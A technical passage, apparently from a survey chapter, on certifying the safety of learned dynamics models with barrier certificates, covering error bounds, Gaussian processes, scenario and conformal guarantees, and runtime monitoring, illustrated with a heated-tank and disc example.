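B(f̂(x)) ≥ L_B·ε(x) at every x with B(x) ≥ 0.

For the tank read once a minute, with B = 80 − T, the left side is 0.905B + 0.95. The prediction can be off by up to 10 °C at 70 °C, but by only 0.95 °C at 80 °C.

*Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints* (2022) also allows for errors in the barrier and its gradient. If the gradient can be off by up to e, the real Lie derivative can be lower by up to another e·(‖f̂‖ + ε), so a faster system needs a larger margin.

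### Why a low test error is not enough

Suppose the real system is the disc example with the weak spot, and the fitted model misses the strip and predicts a = −0.1 at every angle. The model's trajectories move inwards at a speed of 0.1 everywhere on the circle, so the disc is forward invariant for the model, and the margin covers any error up to 0.1.

The actual error on the circle is the missing bump, 0.3·exp(−((θ − θ₀)/0.01)²). Its root-mean-square value is

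√(0.09 · 0.01 · √(π/2) / 2π) ≈ 0.013.

Using this number for ε would make the margin seem more than seven times as large as necessary, but the largest error is 0.3, and the real system leaves the disc.

A finite test set can make the model look even better. If the engineer tests it at 100 random angles, there is a 47% chance that every error is below 0.001.

An average error can limit the largest error if one also knows how steep the error can be. A peak of height H with slopes of at most L has to be at least 2H/L wide at its base, so it contributes at least H³/(3πL) to the mean square over the circle. Hence

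H ≤ (3πL · RMS²)^(1/3).

With the bump's slope of 25.73 and the exact RMS, this gives H ≤ 0.35, which is correct but too large to be useful when the margin is 0.1. To bring the bound down to 0.1, the RMS would have to be about 0.002, a fiftieth of the margin, and it would have to be the average over the whole boundary instead of a sample. The bound is harder to tighten in higher dimensions, because halving it takes an RMS 2.8 times smaller on a one-dimensional boundary and 11 times smaller on a five-dimensional one.

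In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) consider a target function known only to belong to a class that contains the ReLU networks of a given architecture. They prove that the number of samples any training algorithm needs to guarantee a given accuracy at every input grows exponentially with both the network depth and the input dimension. This is because a few ReLU units can make a narrow bump, which an algorithm cannot detect if no sample falls on it. The result covers the worst case in the class, so a system about which more is known may need far fewer samples.

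Learning which inputs are safe, without a model of the dynamics, has the same problem. One method from Lavanakul and colleagues starts from a set already known to be control invariant. It applies sampled inputs at sampled states for a short time and labels each input by whether the state is still in the set afterwards. A network then learns, for each state, a hyperplane that separates safe inputs from unsafe ones. Their theorem guarantees safety if the hyperplane is correct at every state on the set's boundary, but low training loss on the labelled samples does not establish that it is.

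### Lipschitz constants and nearby data

To bound the error at a state without data, one can start from the nearest measurement and limit how much the error can grow on the way. Let yᵢ be a measured velocity at xᵢ, accurate to within ν, and let L and L̂ be Lipschitz constants of f and f̂. Then

‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ‖yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)‖ + ν + (L + L̂)·‖x − xᵢ‖.

Suppose the tank's readings stop at 65 °C, and above that temperature the reaction adds 0.1 °C per minute for every further degree. The real liquid then warms at a steady 0.5 °C per minute from 65 °C upwards, while the fitted line predicts cooling of 1 °C per minute at 80 °C. Both constants are 0.1, so even with perfect readings the bound at 80 °C is 0.2 × 15 = 3 °C per minute. This exceeds the margin of 1, so the engineer correctly gets no certificate, because the real tank overheats.

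With a reading at 75 °C, the distance would fall to 5 °C and the distance term to 1. But the reading would also show warming of 0.5 where the line predicts cooling of 0.5, and this mismatch alone would use up the margin.

Measured velocities contain errors too, because most sensors record positions or temperatures, and the engineer has to estimate velocities from the differences between readings. If two temperature readings are each accurate to within 0.1 °C and are taken a minute apart, the average rate of change can be off by up to 0.2 °C per minute. If they are taken ten seconds apart, the error can reach 1.2 °C per minute, which is more than the margin.

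The weak point is L, which describes the unknown system. Data can show that a proposed L is too low, but not that it is high enough. On the disc, 72 measurements that miss the bump all equal −0.1, so the steepest slope between neighbours is zero. An engineer who uses that slope as L gets an error bound of zero. With the correct L of 25.73, covering the circle takes 809 samples, the same number as for verifying a model, but each sample is now a measurement on the machine. A defensible L usually comes from physical limits, such as the maximum stiffness of a spring or the maximum rate of a reaction.

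### Gaussian-process confidence bounds

A Gaussian process supplies a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state, and the natural bound is a multiple of σ:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ c·σ(x) at all x, with probability at least 1 − δ.

At a single state, the chance that the true value lies more than c standard deviations from the mean is at most exp(−c²/2). For M states together, the chance that any of them breaks the bound is at most M·exp(−c²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

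c = √(2 ln(M/δ)).

With δ = 1%, c rises only from 4.8 for 1,000 states to 7.4 for 10 billion. Between these states, the continuity of f, μ and σ limits how far the error can grow, which adds to the bound a term that shrinks as the grid gets finer. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, derive a bound from the distribution of the process and this continuity. They also use the distribution to obtain Lipschitz constants that hold with a stated probability.

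In the earlier tank example, with readings up to 65 °C and √η = 5 °C, σ at 80 °C stays close to its prior value. If that value is 2 °C per minute, the error bound there is about 9.6, so a certificate is out of the question. More readings in the wrong place do not help. After n readings at one state, the variance at another state, whose correlation with the first is ρ, is

λ·(1 − ρ²·λ/(λ + σ_noise²/n)).

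As n grows, the variance at 80 °C approaches λ(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation there is still more than 99.9% of its prior value after a million readings at 65 °C. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, analyse how the placement of data affects the variance for a large class of kernels. They also point out the other difficulty, which is that existing bounds rely on prior knowledge that may be missing in practice.

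The kernel encodes that prior knowledge. Suppose that an engineer measures a(θ) on the disc at 72 angles that all miss the bump, with noise of 0.01. The kernel has a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and a length scale √η of 1 radian, so it assumes that a(θ) changes little between neighbouring readings. The posterior standard deviation is then about 0.003 everywhere on the circle, and with c = 4.8 the error bound is about 0.016. This is well within the margin of 0.1, so the engineer gets a certificate even though the real system leaves the disc. With √η = 0.01 radians, which matches the bump, the posterior standard deviation halfway between readings is still 0.1, so the bound there is 0.48 and the engineer gets no certificate. Choosing η by maximising the likelihood does not prevent the false certificate, because readings that miss the bump are more likely under the longer length scale.

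Other bounds treat f as a fixed function and assume a limit on its norm in the space of functions that the kernel generates. The norm measures how large a function is and how quickly it varies. This assumption also depends on the kernel. For √η = 1 radian, the narrow bump has infinite norm, so it exceeds any finite limit.

*Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) uses a bound of this kind that holds with certainty instead of high probability, but is more conservative. The paper replaces the state-dependent bound with a single number for the whole region. This simplifies the controller, but a gap in the data at one place on the edge raises the required margin everywhere. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) assumes that measurement noise has a known upper limit and gives one bound that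 holds with a stated confidence and another that holds with certainty. It applies both bounds to systems with random disturbances, for which even a perfect model yields only a probability of staying safe.

### Known physics with learned corrections

Engineers often know part of the equations. Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, keep a ground vehicle inside a polygon on a map. Their model starts from the bicycle model, which merges the two wheels on each axle into one, and adds a learned correction to each of its two terms:

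dx/dt = (f_phys + Δf) + (g_phys + Δg)·u.

The input u consists of the steering rate and longitudinal force, and it enters the model linearly whatever the networks learn. The safety filter can therefore use a small quadratic program. Setting the learned corrections to zero restores the physical model.

Yu and Scheidegger tested the filter in the driving simulator CARLA, using 397 scenarios for an Audi and 258 for a Lincoln. Their main score, which has a maximum of 1, combines how well the filter recognises when to intervene and the share of correct interventions that kept the vehicle inside. The table gives the best result for each type of model.

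| Model | Audi | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Physics with separate corrections | 0.935 | 0.922 |
| Physics with one unstructured correction | 0.913 | 0.748 |
| Neural ODE without physics | 0.910 | 0.771 |
| Physics alone | 0.896 | 0.905 |

The structure helps, but on the Lincoln the best learned model is only slightly better than the physics model alone, and a correction without the right structure made the filter much worse. None of these scores provides an ε. Yu and Scheidegger limit the Lipschitz constant of some of the learned corrections, but the real vehicle's constant remains unknown. Their filter is also allowed to violate its constraint, at a penalty, when it cannot satisfy it.

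Physics can give a proven bound on a model's error when it limits the size of the terms that the model leaves out. For example, the bicycle model ignores the shift of weight between wheels, which matters at high speed and in abrupt manoeuvres. If that effect has a known upper limit, an engineer could include the limit in the error bound ε. Without a known limit, data from gentle driving would give a small error estimate that does not apply in an emergency, when the vehicle is most likely to be near the boundary of its safe region.

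### Known terms with unknown coefficients

A stronger structural assumption is that the engineer knows every term that can appear in the equations, but not the coefficients. Wooding and colleagues use it to find the k-inductive barriers described earlier for systems with unknown dynamics. They write the next state as

x⁺ = A·D(x),

where D(x) is a dictionary, a list of N functions such as x₁, sin²x₁ and exp(−x₁), and A is an unknown matrix. Put the dictionary values at the recorded states into a matrix D₀ and the states that followed into X₁. Then X₁ = A·D₀. If the rows of D₀ are linearly independent, there is a matrix Q with D₀Q = I, and so A = X₁Q. At least N noise-free transitions therefore determine the dynamics exactly, including at states the trajectory never visited.

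Wooding and colleagues tested the method on a polynomial system with five dictionary terms, a pendulum, and a system with exponentials and squared sines, whose dictionary has six terms. A trajectory of six states was enough to recover the polynomial system, and seven states were enough for the third system. For that system, they trained a barrier with four hidden units on 1,000 points computed from the recovered model, allowing B to worsen for one step. dReal found a counterexample to the first candidate. They retrained with 20 points near the counterexample, and the second candidate passed. It fails as an ordinary barrier, though another function might succeed. Wooding and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited in scale by solvers like dReal.

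The proof for the last system covers the box where both coordinates lie between −2 and 2. The definitions assume that the next state is always in that box, but a state that starts at (0.5, −2), a corner of the initial region, leaves it after about 30 steps. Both coordinates keep increasing after that, so the state never enters the unsafe region. The system is safe from this start, but showing this requires the extra argument about what happens outside the box.

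Noise is a serious problem when so few readings determine the model. For the tank, the dictionary needs only a constant and T, so three readings are enough. Readings of 40, 42.85 and 45.43 °C give the correct resting temperature of 70 °C. If the middle reading is 0.1 °C too high, the model settles at 58 °C, and if it is 0.1 °C too low, at 147 °C. Wooding and colleagues collect their data without noise and cite earlier work on noisy data that could extend the method.

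A missing term, such as the tank's reaction, is harder to notice because the model fits the readings below 65 °C perfectly without it. Some related methods allow missing terms if the engineer can bound them, so they need ε again.

Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, deal with noise by keeping many plausible models instead of one. They assume polynomial dynamics with unknown coefficients and a prior distribution for those coefficients and the initial state. The data may consist of noisy outputs that reveal only part of the state. Their sampler works as follows:

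1. It proposes new coefficients and a new initial state, close to the last accepted ones.
2. It simulates the trajectory and computes how likely the recorded outputs would be.
3. It accepts or rejects the proposal at random, with better explanations more likely to pass.
4. It discards the early samples and most of the later ones, so that those it keeps are nearly independent.

A sum-of-squares program then searches for one barrier that works for all models in a training group, and the barrier is then tested on a separate group. In the experiment, the training group had 696 models and the test group 232. If a barrier failed for more than 5% of the plausible models, the chance that 232 random ones would all pass is below one in 100,000. Lefringhausen and colleagues use a more general theorem, which gives a 95% probability of invariance with 99.9% confidence.

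The test system was a two-state model of a nerve cell. Only the first state was measured, 2,000 times, with a noise variance of 0.1. The first equation was known, and the second had three unknown coefficients. The program found a candidate barrier in all 50 repetitions, each with new data. Of these candidates, 36 passed the test group, and all 36 were valid for the true system. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because if 5% of validated barriers were wrong, all 36 would still be correct 16% of the time.

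Because the coefficients apply everywhere, data from the middle of the region also reduce the uncertainty at its edge. A Gaussian process with a short length scale lacks this advantage. But if the assumed form is wrong, the method does not detect the error. For example, if the model assumes straight-line dynamics and many readings are below 65 °C, every plausible model predicts that the tank cools at 80 °C, and a false certificate passes for every model in the test group.

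### CRABS and what followed

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) combines a learned model, a barrier and a controller in one loop. Its method, CRABS, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a controller (the "policy") improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. CRABS starts from a policy that is safe but earns little, and aims to avoid any safety violations, including during training.

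The model predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. If the model is calibrated, which here means that the set always contains the true next state, then a barrier that stays nonnegative on every predicted set also holds for the real system. CRABS defines the barrier B by a formula that makes it positive at the starting state and negative at every unsafe state. Training then only has to ensure that no certified state can lead outside the certified set. A sampling procedure repeatedly searches for the worst certified states, and training corrects the barrier and the policy there.

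CRABS explores by adding noise to the certified policy's actions. It checks several of these noisy actions against the model and takes one whose predicted next states all lie in the certified set. If it finds none, it uses the certified policy's original action. The new data improve the model, which shrinks the sets of predicted next states, so the certified set can grow.

Luo and Ma used four simulated tasks with two to four state variables:

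- Upright: keep a pendulum upright, with a tilt of at most 1.5 radians.
- Tilt: hold the same pendulum at the largest angle at which it can balance.
- Move: push a cart towards the side while its pole stays within 0.2 radians and the cart within 0.9 of the centre.
- Swing: swing the pole on the cart as far as possible, up to 1.5 radians.

CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task. Four other methods had at least 80 unsafe trajectories on the simple pendulum and several hundred on some tasks. These counts exclude unsafe trajectories in the 40,000 steps of earlier data that two of those methods received. On the Move and Swing tasks, an ordinary method without safety constraints earned the highest reward. CRABS violated the constraints many times when a hand-made safe region replaced its learned barrier, which suggests that the learned barrier mattered.

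These zeros are observations, because neither step of the argument was proved. The search for the worst states is not a sound verifier. Luo and Ma also did not prove that the model was calibrated. They trained several networks and used their predictions as the set of possible next states, which they call a heuristic, and they describe calibration as an open problem. Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. If five networks learn the disc's dynamics only from angles outside the strip, all five may predict a = −0.1 inside it, and the small differences between them would suggest an error near zero.

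Later work has tried to justify calibration more rigorously. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a Gaussian process whose confidence intervals contain the true dynamics with high probability. The method draws whole functions from the process and enforces the constraints on each. With enough draws, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics at every state, so constraints that hold for all the draws also hold for the real system.

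The difficulty is the number of draws required. Suppose a function counts as close only if eight independent coefficients each fall in an interval with a 10% probability. On average, one draw in 100 million then qualifies, and getting at least one with 99% confidence takes about 460 million draws. The paper acknowledges that the number required for its formal guarantee can be large, and reports that far fewer draws gave safe policies in practice. The guarantee no longer applies with fewer draws.

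### Collecting data near the boundary

Measurements near the edge of the safe region improve all these bounds, but mistakes there do the most harm. Before moving the system there, the engineer needs a way to bring it back that works under every model still considered possible.

The readings show that the liquid in the tank warms by 0.5 °C per minute at 65 °C when the heater adds 5 °C per minute. If this rate changes by at most 0.1 °C per minute for each further degree, it is at most 2 °C per minute at 80 °C. Switching off the heater lowers the rate by 5 °C per minute, so the liquid would cool by at least 3 °C per minute anywhere between 65 °C and 80 °C. The engineer can therefore let the temperature rise above 65 °C, provided that she can switch off the heater without delay. At 70 °C, where the fitted line predicts no change, the liquid warms by 0.5 °C per minute. This refutes the model while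 the liquid is still 10 °C below the 80 °C limit.

The plan depends on the assumption about steepness before any data can test it. If a reaction began abruptly at 72 °C and added 7 °C per minute, the liquid would keep warming by 1.8 °C per minute with the heater off.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* uses this kind of reasoning for the cautious exploration described earlier. The system takes measurements where the uncertainty exceeds a chosen tolerance. As the measurements rule out more of the possible dynamics, the set of states it can safely return to may grow. The paper proves that the system stays safe throughout and, within a bounded time, reduces the uncertainty to the tolerance everywhere it can safely go. It also shows how to take several measurements along one trajectory without updating the model after each.

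Safe learning can start from modest knowledge of the system. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) assumes a linear approximation that a controller can stabilise and learns the remaining nonlinear part with a Gaussian process while the system runs. The inputs have to disturb the process enough to be informative without breaking its limits. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes a known control barrier function but unknown dynamics. Its method explores when staying safe requires it, whereas many others explore to enlarge the safe set or earn more reward. This reduces the number of experiments, but the barrier function may be the hardest part to supply, since whether a function qualifies depends on the dynamics.

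### Disturbances, sensor errors and wear

A certificate that covers the model error can still fail because of influences that neither f nor f̂ contains. If a disturbance changes the velocity by at most w, the margin has to cover both:

∇h·f̂ ≥ ‖∇h‖·(ε + w).

The tank's margin at 80 °C disappears if the room warms from 20 to 30 °C, because the liquid then loses 1 °C per minute less. If the model can also be wrong by up to 0.8 °C per minute, the margin disappears when the room reaches 22 °C. If random disturbances have no upper limit, as with Gaussian noise, no margin guarantees that the state stays inside the safe region forever, so the claim has to be a probability, usually over a fixed period.

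Sensor errors affect the controller first. A thermostat that cuts the power above 75 °C keeps the liquid below 80 °C if the thermometer reads less than 5 °C low. If it reads 6 °C low, the power stays on until the liquid reaches 81 °C. For a general controller, suppose the estimated state may be wrong by up to s and, for a fixed input, the left side of the barrier inequality changes by at most K per unit change in state. The inequality then needs an extra margin of K·s at the estimated state.

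A constant sensor error can also pass unnoticed into the model. If the thermometer always reads 2 °C low, the liquid is at 82 °C when the display shows 80 °C. Only a second instrument would reveal the error, because the training data, the test data and the certificate are all consistent with one another.

Wear changes f. At 80 °C the tank loses 6 °C per minute to a room at 20 °C, while the heater adds 5. If deposits on the wall reduce the heat loss by more than a sixth, the liquid warms at 80 °C instead of cooling, and the old certificate is false even though nobody has changed the model or the controller.

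Comparing measured with predicted velocities during operation can catch such changes. If they differ by more than ε after allowing for measurement error, the bound no longer holds, and the system can then move to a safer state while engineers update the model. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* describes a related approach in which such events trigger new learning. But a monitor tests the bound only at the states the system visits, so if the tank normally runs at 60 °C, a reaction above 65 °C can develop without triggering an alarm.

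## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

The error bounds in the previous section require knowledge of the real system, such as a Lipschitz constant or the terms in its equations. Samari and colleagues contrast guarantees of this kind with statistical ones, which are based on random sampling. An engineer can get a statistical guarantee by running the system many times, but the guarantee allows for a small share of failures.

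### A thousand safe runs

Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 starting states at random, runs the tank for an hour from each, and never sees it leave its limits. Let p be the unknown probability that a run is unsafe. If the runs are independent, the chance that N of them are all safe is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.3% and N = 1,000 this is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0496, so a system that fails in 0.3% of runs or more would pass the test less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 gives the bound that holds with 95% confidence:

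p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If all 1,000 runs are safe, the upper bound on the probability of an unsafe run is 0.299% at 95% confidence and 0.69% at 99.9% confidence. If 5 of the 1,000 runs had been unsafe, the binomial distribution would give a bound of about 1.05% at 95% confidence.

The calculation uses no Lipschitz constant or equations, and it doesn't depend on the number of state variables. If the runs took place on the real machine, it isn't affected by model error either. But the bound shrinks slowly, so the engineer needs about 3 million safe runs to show that fewer than one run in a million is unsafe. The runs also have to be independent, and a thousand runs in the same week are not, because they share the same weather.

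About 2 in 100,000 random starts in the disc with the weak spot lead to an exit, so the 0.3% bound is correct even though the disc is not forward invariant.

### What the probability refers to

A percentage in a safety claim can describe the starting states, the system or the procedure that produced the claim.

- "At least 99.7% of starting states are safe" describes a distribution of starts. In a deterministic system each start is either safe or unsafe, and the percentage is the share of safe ones.
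- "From this state, the system stays safe for an hour with probability 99%" describes a system with random disturbances. Two runs from the same start can end differently.
- "With 95% confidence" describes the procedure. If many engineers repeated the whole test with new random data, at most 5% of them would end up with a false bound. Any one bound is simply true or false.

Many results combine a confidence over the sampled data with a probability that the system stays safe. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows, with confidence 1 − δ over the sampled data, that the system stays safe for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − ε. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where δ covers "probably" and ε covers "approximately".) The confidence applies to each starting state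 separately, so it doesn't follow that the bound holds for all starting states at once.

A high share of safe starts can hide a complete failure at the edge. Take the unit disc with

dθ/dt = 1, dr/dt = r(r − 0.9995).

States with a radius below 0.9995 spiral inwards, and those with a larger radius spiral out of the disc. The safe starts fill 0.9995², or 99.9%, of the disc's area, but every start within 0.0005 of the edge fails. A test with 1,000 random starts has a 37% chance of missing this ring. Computing the velocity at any single point on the edge would reveal the problem, because the state moves outwards there at a speed of 0.0005. The failing 0.1% matters a great deal if the plant normally runs at its limit, as many do for efficiency.

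### The scenario approach

The scenario approach trains a barrier on randomly sampled cases and then bounds the probability that the barrier fails on a new case. Counting safe runs gives a percentage but doesn't produce a barrier. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) applies the scenario approach to systems whose equations are unknown.

Their certificate covers a fixed time T. As usual, B must be nonnegative at every initial state and negative at every unsafe state. Along each trajectory it may fall, but only at a rate below

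(lowest B among initial states − highest B among unsafe states)/T.

B then cannot fall from any initial value to an unsafe one within time T. For example, suppose the tank's heater runs at 8 °C per minute, the liquid starts between 40 °C and 50 °C, and B is 80 minus the liquid's temperature in °C. Over four minutes, B may fall by up to 30/4 = 7.5 per minute. The liquid warms by at most 6 °C per minute, so the certificate is valid for those four minutes, although the liquid later passes 80 °C.

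Training works as follows:

1. The engineer draws N initial states at random and records each trajectory at a series of times.
2. A penalty on a grid of initial and unsafe states gives B the right signs there. This part needs no trajectories.
3. For each recorded trajectory, the program finds the steepest fall of B between two readings. Training reduces the worst of these falls.
4. The program works mainly with a small set of trajectories. It adds another only if that trajectory has a larger loss and calls for a conflicting change in the weights.

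The trajectories in the final small set are a compression set, which means that training on them alone would produce the same network. If there are three of them, the other 997 had no influence on B and can serve as a test. But nobody chose the three in advance, so the bound has to allow for every possible choice. In a simple version, the probability that a barrier with a failure rate above ε passes is at most

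C(N, k)·(1 − ε)^(N − k),

where k is the size of the compression set and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose it. For k = 3, N = 1,000 and a fixed confidence of 99%, this gives ε ≈ 2.3%. Rickard and colleagues use a sharper formula, which gives about 1.4% and also allows for k being unknown beforehand.

A trajectory could still violate the condition between two readings. To rule this out, the recorded falls must stay below the permitted rate by at least

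d = Δ·v·(G·L_f + v·L_G).

Here Δ is the longest gap between readings, v is the highest speed, G is the largest length of ∇B, and L_f and L_G are the Lipschitz constants of f and ∇B. The state moves at most Δ·v between readings, and the bracket limits how much the rate of B can change per unit of distance. If the tank's heater is at 5 °C per minute, B = 80 − T, and there is one reading a minute, then d is 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 °C per minute. So the method still needs a Lipschitz constant of the unknown system, and the experiments used estimates.

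On a two-dimensional model of a jet engine, Rickard and colleagues repeated the procedure five times with 1,000 trajectories each. The average bound ε on the probability that a new trajectory violates the certificate's conditions was 1.49% at 99% confidence, which corresponds to a compression set of three or four trajectories. The computation took 367 seconds. An earlier method that samples pairs of successive states needed 257,149 pairs and 5,123 seconds, but its guarantee, at the same confidence, covers every state. The gap in sample size widens quickly as the dimension grows. For a four-dimensional system, the earlier method would need at least 10¹⁹ samples. The scenario method used 100 trajectories, but its bound allowed up to 21.5% of new trajectories to violate the conditions.

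Counting unsafe trajectories gives a lower percentage from the same data. If all 1,000 jet-engine trajectories were safe, then at most 0.46% of new ones are unsafe, at 99% confidence. The scenario bound of 1.49% is higher because it concerns a stricter property, that B meets its conditions along a new trajectory. But the scenario method also gives the engineer B, which can be used in a controller or a monitor.

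Other methods sample states instead of trajectories. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) does this for systems driven by continuous random noise, and its certificate meets the conditions except on a small set of states. The paper's safety probability holds only if the conditions are also true on those states, because many trajectories can pass through even a small set. The weak strip, for example, covers 0.33% of the disc's directions, but every trajectory that starts away from the centre crosses it once per lap.

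The bounds can be loose when the system is a controller still in training. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, compute a cautious safe region and a less cautious one, then train the controller further on the states between them. On a simulated four-legged robot, this lowered the violation bound from 11% to 9% for the cautious region and from 41% to 18% for the other. These figures may be too low, because the printed formula appears to be missing a term, ln(1/δ)/N. With a single parameter and no observed violations, the formula gives a bound of zero for any number of runs, but 1,000 safe runs support a bound no lower than 0.3%.

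### Stochastic barrier certificates

With random disturbances, a barrier can rise on one run and fall on another from the same state, so the condition applies to its average. Let W be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 at every state outside the safe set. Suppose that from every safe state x, the average of W at the next state is at most W(x). A sequence of random values with this property is called a supermartingale. Then

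probability of ever leaving the safe set ≤ W(x₀),

where x₀ is the starting state. In the sign convention used so far, the barrier is B = 1 − W, and B(x₀) is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever.

To see why, we can stop each run when it first leaves the safe set. Since W never rises on average, its average over the stopped runs is at most W(x₀). W is at least 1 for the runs that left and at least 0 for the others, so the share that left is at most W(x₀). Replacing 1 with a level c gives Ville's inequality: the probability that W ever reaches c is at most W(x₀)/c. For example, a gambler who starts with €1 and plays only fair games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding €20.

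Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give an example in which the next state is (0.5 + 1.5ξ)·x(1 − x²), with ξ drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and the safe set is −1 < x < 1. Take W = x². The average of (0.5 + 1.5ξ)² is exactly 1, so the average of W at the next state is x²(1 − x²)², which is at most x². Starting from x = 0.4, the system stays safe with a probability of at least 1 − 0.4² = 84%. This bound is correct but weak, because the system never leaves the safe set. The factor 0.5 + 1.5ξ is at most 2 in size and x(1 − x²) is at most 0.385 in size, so the next state is at most 0.77 in size.

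Most systems eventually leave any bounded set under unbounded noise, so W must be allowed to rise slightly on average. If its average rises by at most c per step, the probability of leaving within K steps is at most W(x₀) + cK. Suppose the tank is read once a minute, its noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and its temperature must stay within 10 °C of 70 °C. With W = ((T − 70)/10)², the average value of W at the next reading is 0.819W + 0.0004, so c = 0.0004. Starting from 70 °C, the probability of leaving the range is at most 2.4% over an hour and 58% over a day. The true risk is far smaller, because the temperature typically stays within about half a degree of 70 °C. A W that grows faster than the square would give a tighter bound.

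Computing these averages requires the distribution of the disturbances, which engineers rarely know. Wu and colleagues assume the equations are known and only the disturbances must be sampled. One of their methods searches for a barrier that satisfies its inequality at every state for each sampled disturbance. It needs no Lipschitz constant, and the number of samples it needs depends on how many coefficients the barrier has. Wu and colleagues also question a step in several earlier proofs, which choose the barrier after seeing the data but apply a bound meant for a function chosen in advance. The compression bound avoids this mistake by counting all possible choices.

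*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) removes the time limit. It bounds the probability that the system safely reaches a smaller set within a finite time, and no disturbance can push the system out of that smaller set.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound on the next one. For a learned dynamics model, the score of a run can be the largest difference between f and f̂ along it. The engineer records the scores of n calibration runs, sorts them, and takes as the bound r the one at position

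k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With n = 99 scores and α = 5%, r is the 95th smallest score. The next run's score is at most r with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof needs only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. When n = 99, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. Independent runs from the same distribution are exchangeable, but runs on a machine that is wearing out are not, because later runs tend to have larger errors. The method needs at least 19 runs for α = 5% and at least 999 for α = 0.1%.

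The 95% is an average over both possible calibration sets and new runs. With 99 calibration runs, the true probability varies from set to set around 95%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

The bound r can replace the worst-case ε in the transfer condition. If r for the tank is 0.8 °C per minute, the model's margin of 1 °C per minute at 80 °C is large enough, and a new run stays below 80 °C with a probability of at least 95%. The errors need to be small only along the trajectories that occur, not at every state. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) instead uses conformal bounds to build a set around each predicted state that should contain the true state, and checks whether these sets avoid the unsafe states. It accounts separately for the share of starting states that fail this check. If the predictions can fail in 5% of runs and 0.3%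 of starting states fail the check, the total risk is at most 5.3%.

Using r to design the controller creates a difficulty, because the new controller takes the system to other states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that reverses the effect of the input. The model is dx/dt = u, the true system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, and the safe states are x ≥ 0. Suppose the calibration runs start between 0 and 1 and last 5 time units with u = −0.1. The true state rises, so all runs are safe, and with many runs the 95% bound on the error is about 0.42.

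A safety filter with this margin and α(h) = 0.1h requires u ≥ 0.42 − 0.1x. On the true system this positive input drives the state down, and every run leaves the safe set within two time units. At x = 1 the error with the filter is 0.96, more than twice the calibrated bound. The guarantee was correct for the old controller, under which no run was unsafe.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose changing the controller in small steps and collecting new calibration runs after each. They keep the guarantee valid between calibrations by bounding how much the error can grow from one controller to the next. To set that bound, they analyse how strongly trajectories respond to a change of controller, which again requires some knowledge of the system.

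### Monitoring a barrier during operation

Since conditions can change after deployment, Cao and colleagues test a learned stochastic barrier while the system runs. Their monitor needs neither a model of the dynamics nor calibration runs. At each step it looks at the change in W,

δ = W(next state) − W(present state).

If the barrier is valid, δ is at most zero on average. The monitor keeps a running score M, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + λδ at each step. It sets λ ≥ 0 before the next state is known, in effect betting that W will rise. λ is large when W has been rising recently and zero when W has been falling. λ never exceeds 1/W(present state), so the factor 1 + λδ cannot be negative.

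If the barrier is valid, each factor is at most 1 on average, so M is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The monitor can therefore check M after every step and raise an alarm at 20 without increasing the chance of a false alarm, which would grow with each step if it ran separate 5% tests. The 5% limit applies to each episode, or run of the system, because M restarts at 1 each time. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 100 episodes at 5%, the engineer has to raise the threshold to 2,000.

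Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. With a valid barrier, the highest false-alarm rate for any starting state was 0.9%. They also tested a barrier trained on samples for another system, which was invalid. With a stricter threshold early in each run, the alarm rate for this barrier exceeded 5% for 78% of the starting states. With a simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when W reaches 20 times its starting value, the rate exceeded 5% for 24% of them.

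They also tested a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a pretrained network that turns camera images and a written task into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and an alarm stopped the arm. The table gives percentages of runs, which for the robot include only the runs with faults.

| System | Alarm | Unsafe without stopping | Unsafe with stopping |
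|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with added disturbance | 47.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid trained barrier | 46.7 | 42.9 | 22.7 |
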